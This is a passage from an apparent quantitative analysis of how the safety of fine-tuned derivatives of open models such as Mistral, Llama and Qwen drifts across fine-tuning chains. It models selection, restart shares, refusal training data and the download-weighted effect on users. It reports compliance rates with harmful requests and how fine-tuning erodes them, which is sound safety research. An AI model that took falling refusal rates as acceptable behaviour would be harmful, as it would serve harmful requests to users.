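Selection also needs a continuing supply of models that are safer than their parents. Unlike a perfect bell curve, a real population has a safest model. Suppose that model's rate starts 30 points below the average and every fine-tune adds exactly 5.5 points. After six rounds, even its descendants would be less safe than the original average, whatever people preferred. But fine-tunes vary in their effects, and the 15 separate fine-tunes of Mistral changed its rate by between −15 and +16 points, with a standard deviation of about 9. People could therefore hold the average steady by building on the fine-tunes that improved safety, if they could identify them.

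The number of fine-tunes between rounds of selection matters too. Frank gives the example of sperm production in animals, where cells copy their DNA many times before selection acts on the offspring. Likewise, a developer might fine-tune a model three times before publishing it. Selection among published models would then have to cancel a shift of 16.5 points at once. With the original spread of 15 points, a model one standard deviation less safe than another would have to leave 67% fewer derivatives.

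When people do go back to the official release, selection among derivatives has less to act on, because it affects only the share of new models whose parents are derivatives. The straight-line rule becomes

x = x0 + (δ − (1 − r)·k·Var(x)) / r.

Suppose selection is half as strong as it would need to be to cancel the tilt in a population with no restarts. Selection of that strength cuts Mistral's shift from 22 points to 14 when the restart share is 25%, but only from 7 points to 6 when it is 79%.

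### Which assumption matters most

The average over published models depends most on the tilt, because the tilt's size is so uncertain. Mistral's average rise per fine-tune ranged from 1.9 to 8.1 points, depending on the order of the tasks. At a restart share of 79%, that gives a shift of 2 to 10 points. Lowering the restart share from 90% to 50% makes less difference. With the average tilt, it increases the shift from 6 points to 11.

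The tilt may even be zero for some kinds of fine-tuning. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. The medical models' rate of safety violations was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and only seven of the 14 had a lower rate. The direction often depended on the developer. UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models were less safe. If the average tilt among medical models is zero, neither long chains nor a lack of selection would make them less safe on average.

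Developers can also change the bias. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added examples of refusals to the training data, Llama ended at about 1%. If half of all fine-tunes included such examples and ended at that level, the two-state rule with a restart share of 79% would put the average at 12% instead of 24%. Keeping the average at the official model's 5.8% would require nearly four fifths of fine-tunes to include them, which would also cause some over-refusal.

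The choice of which official release to fine-tune can matter as much as anything that happens afterwards. Mistral's release complied with 52.1% of the harmful requests and Llama's with 5.8%. If 30% of new derivatives switched from Llama's release to Mistral's, the average compliance rate would rise by about 14 percentage points without any change in the tilt. Developers have switched on this scale before, from Meta's models to Alibaba's, though such a switch need not lead to less safe models.

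The effect on the typical user depends mostly on how much use goes to derivatives. In one family of small Qwen models, the official versions receive over 80% of downloads. If the same were true of Llama, a shift of 19 points among its derivatives would raise the average across Llama use by less than 4 points. If closed models also account for 80% of all AI use, the average across all AI use would rise by less than one point.

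These estimates would be too low if users favoured the less safe derivatives, or if they made wide use of private ones, which download counts exclude. If half of all use went to private derivatives with Llama's shift of 19 points, those derivatives alone would raise the use-weighted average by more than 9 points.
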